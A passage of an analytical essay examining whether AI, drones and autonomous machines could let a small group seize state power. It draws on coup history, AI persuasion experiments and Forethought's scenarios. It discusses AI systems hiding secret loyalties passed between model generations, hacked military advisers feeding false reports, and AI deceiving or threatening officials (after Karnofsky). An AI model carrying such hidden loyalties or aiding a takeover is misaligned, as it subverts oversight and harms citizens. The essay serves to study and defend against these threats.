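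President Zelensky said the operation took more than eighteen months to prepare and used as many operators as drones. So the supervision ratio was 1, and there were more than a few dozen operators, not counting the people who planned the operation or supplied and protected the operators.

If each of 117 people had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the plan, it would have had about a 31 per cent chance of staying secret. Either Ukraine was fairly lucky or members of a disciplined secret service are less likely to leak than that, perhaps because many of them don't learn what they are working on until the end. Coup plotters would find this secrecy harder to copy because they live within reach of the police they are plotting against, while most of the Ukrainian officers had their own government's protection.

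Israel carried out a comparable operation in Iran less than two weeks later. Its intelligence service used drones inside the country to attack air defences and missile launchers, reportedly after many months of preparation, while Israeli aircraft bombed other targets. The attacks killed several of Iran's most senior commanders on the first night. Iran named replacements within days and kept firing missiles at Israel.

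### From killing to ruling

Ukraine and Israel wanted to weaken enemy states, not govern the bases they attacked. Coup plotters, however, may soon need the officials and communications networks they attack.

Killing a leader also passes his authority to someone else, usually a deputy with good reason to hunt down the killers. The plotters gain only if the successor is on their side or if officials obey them instead. Denard could put forward Abdallah as leader, whom many Comorians already recognised as a former president. The people behind the Haitian attack had nobody the police would obey.

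Paralysing a government might be more useful than killing its leaders. If drones kept ministers indoors and soldiers in their barracks for a day, the plotters could spend that day winning over commanders. But paralysis that lasted too long would work against them, because officers would find ways to talk to each other, the army would bring up its own drones, and the people of the capital would need food. A few dozen plotters would have to use the time very well, which is presumably why Davidson makes skill at political strategy a condition of his estimate.

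Davidson expects that a coup today would cause uproar and bring the country to a halt, because people wouldn't regard the new government as legitimate. He thinks this would still happen if the plotters had automated only the army. In his view, they could overcome the resistance by using machines that would fire on protesters when human soldiers might refuse, and by replacing workers who go on strike.

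He also mentions a million drones, a hundred times the 10,000, that could follow individuals and make sure they did their jobs. Amodei's swarm has a drone for every citizen, so it would need 10 million in a country of 10 million people. The 10,000 figure is an estimate for the takeover, while the larger ones describe what might be necessary to rule people who don't consent.

A million drones would require 100,000 trusted people at the worked example's rate of one person for every ten machines. A few dozen people could manage that many only if the drones launched, charged, repaired and directed themselves almost perfectly.

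### Would drones look like the winning side?

A small group might avoid most of this if the army gave in at once. Singh's account suggests that soldiers back whoever they expect to win, so the drones might matter most for convincing soldiers that the group had already won. Nobody has tried to seize a country with drones alone, and there are good arguments both for and against it working.

If thousands of drones circled the capital, every officer would see them and know that the others could too, so their presence would start to become common knowledge. The drones would be difficult to count, and nobody on the ground could tell whether 30 people or 3,000 controlled them.

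Forethought lists reasons other forces have stayed out of past coups, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation of key people, confusion until it was too late, and inertia. Drones could produce all of these. A commander who knew a drone was watching his headquarters might wait an hour, and if every commander waited, the plotters would start to look likely to win.

However, an officer who sees a battalion following the plotters' orders learns that several hundred people like him have already gone along with the coup, or at least haven't refused. He can't learn that from seeing drones, which show only that someone has them.

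In an invented example, an officer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that most of the army supports the coup. He would expect to see a battalion on the plotters' side 90 per cent of the time if most of the army does support the coup, and 10 per cent of the time if it doesn't. After seeing one, he should raise his estimate to about 69 per cent.

Now suppose he sees drones and no soldiers. Plotters with the army's support would have less need to rely on machines, so he might expect to see this 30 per cent of the time if the army supports the coup and 60 per cent if it doesn't. His estimate of the chance that the army supports the coup should then fall from 20 to about 11 per cent.

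Drones could also remove one of the main reasons soldiers stand aside. On Singh's account, they dread killing their comrades. An officer who orders his men to shoot at drones doesn't have to worry about that. If drones had already killed some of his soldiers, he might be much more willing to fight, even if he disliked the old government.

He might not realise a coup was happening. Armed drones of unknown origin over a capital look like a foreign attack, and the natural response is to follow the existing chain of command. To correct that impression, the plotters would need to announce who they were, preferably through somebody the army knew, so they would still need a general.

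The closest thing to a test was an attack in Caracas in August 2018, when explosive drones went off near President Nicolás Maduro as he spoke at a military parade. Soldiers in the parade scattered, but no unit is known to have changed sides. The government blamed its opponents and arrested dozens of people, including military officers. The attack is weak evidence because it failed and nobody claimed to have taken power, but it suggests that a group can frighten soldiers without winning their obedience.

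If everyone believed that the drones could beat the army without help, it would hardly matter which side an officer thought his colleagues were on, and he might give in to a force with no human supporters. Amodei's swarm would have this effect if anyone built it, but an army can shoot down many of today's drones, wait for their batteries to run out and attack the people who launch them. A small group with drones like these would still need soldiers to believe that others in the army were on the group's side.

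It would also matter whose drones they were. In one of Forethought's scenarios, combat robots surround the White House on the orders of the head of a government AI project, while military leaders watch helplessly. Those robots belong to the US military, so an officer who saw them might reasonably think that a large part of his own army had joined the coup. In the scenario with the company's chief executive, the drones belong to a private firm, and the same officer would have good reason to treat them as an enemy's. The army gives way in both scenarios, but this is much more plausible in the first.

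## Can AI shrink the circle without robots?

Soldiers who see a battalion obeying the plotters have better reason to expect the coup to succeed than soldiers who see only drones. A small group might therefore want to keep human soldiers and make sure that few of them need to know the aim. In the worked example, cutting the share who know it from one half to one in twenty shrinks the trusted circle from 510 people to 60 without any robots.

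Forethought discusses this possibility under conventional coups and under backsliding, the gradual removal of checks on a head of state. AI could take over the jobs of officials who might object, make orders look lawful, persuade people, control what officers hear, or make refusal riskier. Researchers have measured AI persuasion in large experiments. For the other mechanisms, the evidence comes mostly from coups and governments that had no AI.

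### Replacing officials who might refuse

An unlawful order usually passes through several offices before anyone acts on it. A lawyer checks it, a budget official releases the money, and somebody drafts the instructions. Any of them can refuse. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused and left. The third official in line carried out the order, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, and he left office the following year.

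Suppose an order has to pass 20 officials, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. It gets past all of them about 36 per cent of the time. If software that always complies replaces 15 of them, that rises to about 77 per cent. Real refusals aren't independent, since one resignation can encourage others. This gives the ruler another reason to prefer software, because software that always complies won't encourage the remaining officials to refuse.

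Forethought worries most about automation in bodies meant to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. In one of its scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems throughout the executive branch will put his directives first, with minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the media protest, but the courts allow it. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the Forethought paper, told 80,000 Hours that automation could also mean fewer whistleblowers, because there may be no good way for an AI system to report wrongdoing.

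The South Korean government evidently regards officials' refusal to obey orders as a protection. *South Korea pushes for soldiers, civil servants to have right to refuse* (Hwang, 2025) reports that, after the president's failed attempt to seize power in 2024, the government announced plans to abolish rules that obliged civil servants to follow even improper or unlawful commands. A right to refuse would offer no protection in posts where software had replaced the civil servant.

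Replacing officials quietly is hard, however. Many government decisions are valid only if a particular official makes them, so a ruler would have to change the law or keep a compliant person to sign. Dismissing thousands of people is also a public act, and the president in Forethought's scenario has to win a political fight before he gains anything. He might win it by promising voters cheaper and faster services. He would then depend heavily on the few people who set the software's instructions, and some of them would probably have to know his aim.

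### Making orders look lawful

A soldier who thinks an order is lawful has little reason to ask what it is for. AI could help a ruler by finding gaps in constitutional safeguards and drafting emergency decrees. Forethought adds that governments often have legal powers they don't fully use because they lack staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could investigate every prominent opponent for offences that officials usually ignore. Each case might be legally sound, and the people working on it would not need to know about any larger plan.

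South Korea shows how far soldiers will go when their orders have legal form. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution allows a president to declare martial law in an emergency, but the Assembly can end it by a vote.

Kwak Jong-keun, who led the army's special forces, sent soldiers to parliament on the defence minister's orders. He says he then defied an order to remove the lawmakers by force because he judged it "clearly illegal", according to Bloomberg's *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers* (2024). He made this claim three days later on an opposition lawmaker's YouTube channel, when he had good reason to distance himself from the attempt. But the lawmakers did stay, and they voted to end martial law about two and a half hours after the declaration.

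Martial law was enough to bring armed soldiers to parliament without anyone persuading them to support a coup, but it was not enough to get them to drag legislators out, which was the act that mattered most. Better legal drafting would probably not have changed this, because no argument could make that act look routine.

American military law makes a similar distinction. The Omaha Daily Record reprinted an article by researchers who surveyed US troops, which says that soldiers can face prosecution for obeying "manifestly unlawful" orders and that some analysts doubt whether troops can recognise them. AI-generated legal arguments would help a plotter most with orders whose legality is doubtful. A plan that used only such orders would take longer and give courts more chances to intervene.

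### What the persuasion experiments found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several universities studied what makes a chatbot persuasive by testing 19 AI models on more than 76,000 people and over 700 political issues (AISI, *How do AI models persuade?*). Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June.

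They ran four experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was human. They measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

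The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and had a strong incentive to win, with prizes of up to £1,000. Most later made a second attempt after coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
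|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of people.

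The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims in a conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling them apart.

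The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first.

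### Why turning an officer is different

Participants in the donation experiment could lose at most £1, while an officer who joins a coup risks his career, his liberty and perhaps his life. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their participants had volunteered to talk to strangers by text, and that an AI might not be more persuasive than people the audience already knows and trusts. An officer deciding whether to join a coup can consult such people, including comrades he has served with for twenty years.

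He also has to weigh more than opinions about policy. In the earlier example, an officer went along with a coup only if he thought it more than 60 per cent likely to succeed. If an AI halved the value he put on standing by the lawful government, that threshold would fall only to 55 per cent. He would still need to believe that the coup was likely to succeed, and to judge that, he would want to know who else had joined.

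Recruiting an officer also means telling him about the plot. If he isn't convinced, he can report it to the police, a risk that doesn't arise when persuading voters. Suppose an AI won over 48 per cent of the officers it approached, as it did with opponents in the experiments, and half of the others reported the approach. Each conversation would have a 26 per cent chance of exposing the plot, so the plot would have only about a 5 per cent chance of surviving ten conversations. Even if nine officers in ten agreed to join and half the rest reported it, that chance would rise only to about 60 per cent.

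Persuasion is safer for a plotter when it doesn't reveal a plot. A politician can openly try to persuade millions of people that the courts are corrupt or that an emergency justifies new powers. If he succeeds, officials may later carry out his orders because they agree with what they think is his purpose. But an executive coup can take years, and the effects of persuasion fade, so he would have to keep reaching the same people. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations with an AI maintain its effect or add to it. Fading over months would hardly matter on the night of a military coup, but an officer may not spend 14 minutes reading messages that night.

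### Controlling what officers are told

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a few senior officers stage a coup without first winning over the rest of the army. Most of the army relies on the same AI system for strategic advice. The officers hack into the system and use it to tell everyone at once that the coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. The plotters then occupy the main government buildings, and nobody in the army seriously resists.

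The scenario applies Singh's theory that soldiers join the side they expect to win. A shared adviser is especially dangerous because people can mistake one source for many. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that most of the army supports the coup. Five colleagues then tell him that it does, and each report is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the reports are independent, he should raise his estimate to about 98 per cent. If all five colleagues are repeating the same AI system, their reports count as only one, and he should raise it to about 43 per cent.

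Armies seem to be moving towards this kind of reliance. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports that AI agents are increasingly promoted for analysing intelligence, combining data and managing battles. It argues that these agents take over interpretation, so human judgment has little effect at that stage. The paper is about the lawful use of weapons, but the same weakness would help a plotter, because an officer who can't see how a system combined its reports will struggle to notice that somebody has tampered with them.

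But officers can also learn what is happening by telephone, from television and by seeing it themselves. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized control of Algiers to stop Algeria from becoming independent. President Charles de Gaulle went on the air and forbade soldiers to obey them. The generals controlled the chain of command, but many conscripts heard him on small transistor radios in their barracks and refused to cooperate. The revolt collapsed within days.

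Modern plotters would have to silence or discredit many more channels than that. AI could help by producing convincing fake messages, which would also make genuine ones easier to doubt. Confusion alone might keep some units in barracks, but it wouldn't get a unit to arrest anyone. A commander who can't tell which orders are real may also stick to the last ones he trusted.

### Watching for refusal

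Mass surveillance used to need a large staff. In 1989, the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees and perhaps twice as many informers in a country of 16 million. AI can read messages and watch video with far fewer staff, so fewer people would know whom the ruler was watching and be able to warn the targets.

Surveillance would also make it harder to obey orders slowly. On the night of Yoon's declaration, soldiers arrived at South Korea's election commission with orders to take its servers. They believed the orders were illegal, so they stalled, partly by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store, according to The Korea Times (2024). A member of parliament credited this passive resistance with keeping the servers in the building.

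Eating noodles was safer than mutiny because the soldiers could deny that they were refusing orders. If software had tracked their positions and reported the delay within minutes, they would have had to choose between obeying and refusing openly. Some would probably have obeyed, but others might have refused. Open refusal is easier for other soldiers to see and copy, so the surveillance could have left the plotters worse off.

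Surveillance also can't punish anyone by itself. In October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The East German authorities knew about the march beforehand and had forces ready, but the forces did not shoot. The ruling party gave up its monopoly on power within two months. Knowing who will disobey is useful only if enough other people will act on the information. Surveillance therefore helps an established ruler more than a group that no one obeys yet.

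### Acting through other people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AI could be dangerous without a body. He asks readers to imagine a huge number of highly skilled people on another planet who can affect Earth only through the internet. They could earn money, operate machines remotely and find allies, and we would be right to worry about them.

He assumes AI that can do anything a person can do remotely and, for the sake of example, that it arrives around 2036. By his estimate, whoever developed the first such system could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year. The copies could recruit people with honest promises, deception or threats. Their human allies could rent property and run servers that would officially belong to people, so the authorities might not recognise the danger.

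Karnofsky is writing about AI systems that work together against humanity, and he accepts that the details are speculative. Human plotters with the same AI could use it in similar ways. People doing ordinary paid jobs don't need to know what their work is for. AI could manage many such people, replacing human organisers who would have known the aim.

People do accept such work from strangers. European governments accuse Russia of using messaging apps to hire people for arson and sabotage, and some of those arrested say they didn't know who was paying them. But the arrests show that hired strangers are unreliable and easy to catch. A hired stranger can burn down a warehouse, but he also has no authority to make a ministry's guards let him in or a police force follow his orders.

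Karnofsky's argument is therefore more convincing about getting physical work done than about getting a state to obey. He also suggests that AI systems might threaten or deceive people in key positions, such as political leaders. If that worked, they would be able to direct everyone who already obeys those people.

### Who already has people's obedience

The four positions below differ mainly in how many people the plotter can direct without explaining himself.

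| Starting position | People who already obey | People still to be won, or kept from interfering | Where AI would help most without robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Civil servants, soldiers and police, for orders that look lawful | Anyone asked to do something plainly unlawful; judges, legislators and election officials | Legal argument, replacing officials, public persuasion |
| Senior officer | Soldiers in his own command, for orders that look routine | Other commanders; civil servants and the public afterwards | Influencing what other commanders believe |
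| Head of an AI company | Employees, for ordinary company work | Nearly all soldiers, police and officials | Better models than anyone else has; influence through systems the government uses |
| Outsider | Personal followers and people he pays | Everyone in the state | Persuasion and remote recruitment, with models that others also have |

Forethought considers heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI projects the most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup. An outsider starts with no one under his command, and the persuasion experiments give little reason to think that AI could get people to obey him.

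Davidson told Filan that an AI company would have exclusive access to its best models by default, whereas a head of state would have to interfere with their development to get exclusive access. But a head of state can openly demand AI systems that obey him and call this legitimate. A company head would have to hide any such loyalty, and somebody might discover it years later with a better test. The only precedents Davidson gave for corporate coups involved rich American companies in very poor countries, such as the fruit company that arranged a military coup in the original "banana republic".

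Filan also raised the case of Yevgeny Prigozhin, whose Russian mercenaries marched towards Moscow in June 2023. They occupied a military headquarters in Rostov almost unopposed, but no large army unit joined them, and Prigozhin called off the march the next day. He had thousands of armed men who obeyed him, and much of the army stood aside, but he had no one inside the state who would bring the rest of it over to him.

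### Is good advice enough?

Filan asked whether a head of state could carry out an executive coup with exclusive access to excellent AI planning but without loyal AI throughout the military. Davidson answered that this was "a lot less clear" than the route through loyal military AI. He said the most obvious use of AI planning would be to work out how to get loyal systems into important institutions. He thought advice alone might be enough if superintelligent AI were as capable as the boldest forecasts predict, but his example was the rapid design and production of new weapons in automated factories, which would still require machines.

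He does think better AI would help a head of state manoeuvre against resistant courts, parties and officials, especially if they lacked comparable AI. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* also includes a route in which superhuman strategy and persuasion lead others to give up power, though it describes this as even more like science fiction than an automated military coup.

Davidson also distinguishes persuasion from political strategy. Developers train AI on vast numbers of conversations that contain evidence of what persuades people. Political strategy gives much less feedback, because a move may take years to play out and nobody can rerun history to see what a different one would have done. He therefore expects AI to develop strategic skill later than skill in coding or mathematics.

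An AI adviser also can't make people obey. It might tell a president which judge to appoint first, but the legislature would still have to confirm the judge. If an official refuses an order, the adviser can suggest a replacement, but somebody must then agree to take the job. Venezuela's leaders dismantled a democracy without AI. Good advice from an AI might make the same process faster or more likely to succeed, but many people would still have chances to refuse.

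### Soldiers who expect one another to refuse

Forethought claims that soldiers in established democracies are loyal to the law and expect the same of each other. A survey of 818 American service members on active duty in June 2025, run by UMass Amherst's Human Security Lab, supports the first part of this claim. UMass Amherst (2025) reports that 80 per cent understood their duty to uphold the constitution and human rights even against orders. The Omaha Daily Record reports that 9 per cent said they would "obey any order".

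UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders* quotes Charli Carpenter, who directs the lab, as calling whether soldiers would actually refuse "a murkier question". The small minority of 9 per cent would still be around 117,000 of the about 1.3 million people on active duty in the United States, far more than the few hundred soldiers who carried out many African coups. But these people are scattered across units full of colleagues who say they would refuse, and plotters would have to find them and bring them together without anyone noticing.

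South Korea is better evidence than a survey because soldiers there faced a real order when President Yoon declared martial law. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* says that soldiers and police carried out illegal orders half-heartedly and that some actively resisted. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) says lower-ranking soldiers were crucial to stopping Yoon, and I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* describes officers who resisted as the hidden heroes of that night.

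One can reply that this protection nearly failed, even though Yoon had no help from AI. The Asia News Network commentary *Who do the soldiers stand for?* argues that the attempt would probably have succeeded if the special forces' helicopters had arrived 40 minutes earlier and field commanders had not held back. It also says that the generals tried to carry out most of Yoon's illegal orders. Expectations can also change over time. I-CONnect notes that South Korea's president ignored a similar resolution from the National Assembly in 1952.

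AI could weaken these expectations by making it seem that everyone else had already given in. That would work best on people who only have to stand aside. Kwak's soldiers had a harder choice because they would themselves have had to use physical force against elected lawmakers. Better legal arguments or false reports might have persuaded a few of them, but nothing in the persuasion research suggests that AI could reliably get soldiers to do this. As long as people hold posts like these, the informed share will probably stay high.

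South Korea has since given soldiers more reasons to refuse. In February 2026, a court found Yoon guilty of insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison, as Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* reports. The defence ministry is also considering rules that would let soldiers question orders of doubtful legality and sometimes refuse them, according to Hwang's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (2026).

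### Deceived people who change sides

Plotters take a risk when they tell few participants their aim, because the rest have never agreed to it. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, many soldiers were on the streets who later said their officers had told them it was an exercise. Shortly after midnight, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan appeared on television by video call and asked the public to resist. Crowds confronted the soldiers, some of whom surrendered, and the attempt had largely collapsed by morning. The soldiers had good reason to claim ignorance afterwards, but at least some of them were probably telling the truth.

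If each deceived soldier has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the truth in any hour, about 73 per cent will still believe the story after three hours, and about 25 per cent after 13 hours, the average length of a coup by Time's estimate. In practice, soldiers would probably find out together, from a television broadcast.

However, the plotters may need the deception to last only a few hours. If the soldiers learn that they have taken part in a coup after the lawmakers are already in custody, they might fear punishment and decide they are safer if the coup succeeds. AI could also prolong the deception by answering each person's doubts separately, though soldiers who compared the answers might notice that they didn't match.

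A head of state can avoid sudden discovery by removing checks over several years. A clerk or police officer may then never receive an order that reveals the whole plan, and people may disapprove more and more without an obvious moment to stop work. The Turkish example is therefore much better evidence about military coups than about executive ones.

### Rivals with AI of their own

Courts, opposition parties, journalists and soldiers can also use AI. It could help them find flaws in an emergency decree or spot a coordinated propaganda campaign. A soldier who doubted an order could get legal advice within seconds. 80,000 Hours lists competition between AI companies as one reason power might stay widely distributed, because competition would give ordinary users access to increasingly capable models.

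Defenders need comparable AI, though, and they may not have it. Forethought expects the most dangerous capabilities, including strategy and persuasion, to stay within AI companies and governments, where perhaps only a few people could use them. An AI legal adviser is also no help to a soldier if the plotters control it.

Davidson gave Filan another reason why equal access might not be enough. If a ruler has automated a government body, his opponents can't replace its AI with their own. Their AI could analyse and recommend, but it would have no legal authority to act. Davidson accepted that where people still work in the institution and use AI to help them, they could choose a different system. Rival AI is therefore a better defence against a plan that relies on deceiving soldiers and officials than against one that has already replaced them.

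## Which advances would remove the need for trusted soldiers?

Software can replace an official, but replacing a soldier also requires a machine that can do the soldier's physical work. Machines still lack, or only partly have, four of the abilities needed for this. Even a machine with all four would help most plotters only after armies or police forces had bought it in large numbers.

### Five milestones

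Each milestone in the table has a test that an outsider could observe, so a company's own demonstration would not count. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Milestone | Observable test | Posts it would free | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | While an opposing team jams every link, one person directs 20 machines for 24 hours and they complete nine tasks in ten | Pilots and remote drivers of machines that watch streets and block roads | Partial: some weapons reportedly attack without a radio link, but most machines need an operator |
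| Buildings | Machines enter a building they have never seen, whose occupants lock doors and block stairs, and reach a chosen room nine times in ten without remote help | Soldiers who search and occupy ministries and barracks | Works with a person steering, unreliable without one |
| Detention | Machines seize volunteers who resist, seriously injure nobody in 1,000 trials, and guard prisoners for 30 days without human help | Arrest parties and jailers | No dependable ability |
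| Upkeep | A group of machines works for 30 days with nobody touching them, and nine in ten still work at the end | Mechanics, loaders and battery crews | Robots carry supplies, but people load, charge and repair them |
| Deployment | Official staffing plans give machines with these abilities everyday guard and patrol duty in most units of an army or police force | None directly; it puts capable machines where plotters would need them | Not reached: large budgets, few autonomous machines in service |

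Autonomous munitions are only limited evidence that machines could do soldiers' work without supervision. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the V2U, a Russian flying munition that can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia deployed it in February 2025. But somebody still has to prepare and launch each munition, and its job ends when it hits something, whereas a machine that blocks a street has to keep working all day and should take no action for most of that time.

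The detention test is the hardest. To have a 90 per cent chance of guarding a prisoner for 30 days without a failure, a machine could fail only about once in 6,800 hours, or roughly nine months of continuous work. It would also have to avoid hurting people. Even 1,000 trials without a serious injury would show only that the rate of such injuries was probably below 0.3 per cent.

Armies are working on parts of the upkeep problem. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the US Army wants to speed up the fielding of autonomous resupply boats, breaching systems and other machines by fiscal year 2028. An autonomous boat would replace its crew, but someone would still have to repair it. Breaching usually means clearing a path through obstacles such as minefields, so a machine that did it well might still be unable to climb stairs.

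Governments plan to spend heavily on deployment. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that the Pentagon asked to raise its autonomous warfare group's budget from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. But WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that activists at a United Nations conference in November 2026 said armed drones that strike independently had appeared only in select cases. The activists want a ban, so they have no reason to play down how widespread the weapons are.

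### Which milestones shrink the circle most

The worked example had 10 leaders and 1,000 posts, and half of the people in those posts needed to know the aim. Suppose that share is instead 40 per cent for 700 outdoor posts, 65 per cent for 200 posts inside buildings, and 90 per cent for 100 posts that involve arresting or guarding people. In total, 500 people in posts would still need to know the aim, or 510 people including the leaders.

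Today's machines can do the outdoor work, but each needs about two people, one to operate it and one to support it. The supervision milestone would cut the operators to one for every 20 machines, and the upkeep milestone would do the same for the support staff. The next table shows the size of the trusted circle in two cases. In the first, the plotters own the machines and everyone who works on them knows the aim. In the second, the state has deployed the machines and only one in twenty crew members knows the aim. In both cases, the plotters use a machine only where it reduces the number of people they must trust.

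| Abilities reached | Plotters' own machines | The state's machines |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond today's | 510 | 300 |
| Supervision and upkeep | 300 | 234 |
| Buildings and detention | 510 | 110 |
| Supervision, upkeep and buildings | 190 | 105 |
| All four | 110 | 15 |

Plotters with their own robots would first need advances that reduce the supervision and upkeep those robots require. Until both advances arrive, each robot needs more than one trusted person, so even a robot that could arrest a minister would increase the number of people the plotters must trust.

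When the state owns the machines, advances in supervision and upkeep shrink the circle of trusted people much less, because most of the crew are ordinary employees who know nothing of the plot. State deployment alone shrinks the circle from 510 people to 300, as much as those advances do for plotters with their own machines. From 300, supervision and upkeep shrink it only to 234, while buildings and detention together shrink it to 110. But 1,400 people would be working on the 700 deployed machines, and any of them might refuse to continue once they saw what was happening. Advances in supervision and upkeep would cut the 1,400 to 70.

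The example also shows why automating the last task that machines can't do may matter more than further progress on the others. Suppose the state's machines can do everything except detain people, and the circle consists of 105 people: 90 who make arrests and guard prisoners, 10 leaders, and about five who work on the machines. If the machines no longer needed people to supervise or maintain them, the circle would shrink only to 100, but if they could detain people, it would shrink to 15.

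These 90 people also hold the posts where refusal matters most. In Seoul in 2024, soldiers went to parliament as ordered, but the attempt failed partly because their commander, by his own account, refused to have them drag the lawmakers out. Even with machines controlling every street, a ruler would still have needed someone willing to remove the lawmakers.

If the arrests looked lawful enough for ordinary police to make them, few of those 90 people would need to know the plotters' aim. Automating detention would then do little to reduce the number of people the plotters had to trust.

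### Who controls the machines?

Machines that can replace soldiers would help a small group seize power only if the group controlled them. Forethought describes three ways such a group could gain control of machines that an army already uses.

The most open way to gain control of military robots is through a flawed command structure. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots in a hurry as tensions with a rival rise. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first if the two conflict, so the robots would obey some of his illegal orders.

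A rule that stops autonomous military machines from helping with a coup would be hard to write. According to Forethought, designers of today's military AI build it to follow instructions and leave legal compliance to human operators. To stop a coup, an autonomous machine would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insisted was legal, and armies may not trust machines with that judgement. If the machines instead referred every dispute to a committee and always obeyed it, the committee's members could stage the coup.

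The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, partly to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". That would help against a rebellious colonel or a disloyal supplier, but not by itself against a president, who is at the top of the chain. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2026) refers to the "Constitutional chain of command", which suggests that the law should limit whom the machines obey, but it doesn't say what a machine should do when its commander breaks the law.

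Someone could also build a secret loyalty into the machines before the army buys them. Forethought thinks the most likely culprit is an executive of a leading AI company, who could have one generation of AI systems pass the loyalty on to the next. The army might test the machines carefully and find nothing, especially if the company understood the technology much better than the army's testers did. At present, hiding a loyalty in a prominent AI system would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice, but if AI did the research, the executive might not need to tell anyone.

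The third advance is better hacking. Somebody with far better cyber capabilities than everyone else could disable some of an army's machines and take over others. This would be easier if most of the machines shared the same weaknesses, perhaps because one company's AI had designed them all. Forethought says that armies are already vulnerable to cyberattack, but that their systems are not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup.

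Any of these methods could remove the need to tell crew members about the plan. In the example with all four abilities and the state's machines, 15 people knew about it: 10 leaders and five crew members. If the machines obeyed the leaders directly, or the crews believed every order was lawful, only the leaders would need to know.

### Dividing command

Forethought proposes that no single person should control enough military AI systems to stage a coup. One way is to give junior officers small groups of machines, so that a general can use many of them only by going through human subordinates. Another is to require several people to approve orders to a large group of machines. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and perhaps a court could veto unlawful orders.

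If each officer commanded 50 machines, a plot that needed 1,000 machines would need 20 officers. If all of them had to know the aim, the number of people who knew it would grow from 15 to 35. To get back to the old number of 510, the army would need about one officer for every two machines, and it would lose most of the labour that the machines had saved. Armies wouldn't accept that loss, so divided command won't restore the old numbers. But it does put a few people who can refuse where their refusal would do most to stop a plot.

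Who approves orders matters more than how many people must approve them. Suppose an unlawful order needs approval from three officers who decide independently. If each has a 20 per cent chance of approving it, the order passes less than 1 per cent of the time. If the ruler has chosen officers who each have a 90 per cent chance, it passes 73 per cent of the time. Officers may also approve an unlawful order because they believe it is lawful, and a hacker or an AI with a secret loyalty could bypass them altogether.

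The United States is planning a single command for autonomous warfare. In a September 2026 memorandum, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a target of October 2027 for establishing it as a four-star command. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each of the armed services will also set up a component command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the project's leaders set near-term deadlines for the work two months after Hegseth proposed the command.

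Whether this would concentrate control depends on what the new commander is allowed to do. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's proposal for a similar command that would train and equip forces but send them into operations through other commands. That would leave many commanders with their own machines. A single commander directing most of the country's autonomous weapons would be close to what Forethought warns against.

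### Buying from several suppliers

If several companies supply the army's machines, a secret loyalty in one company's products affects only part of the army. Forethought adds that the suppliers must not all rely on the same AI project, since that project could subvert all of their products.

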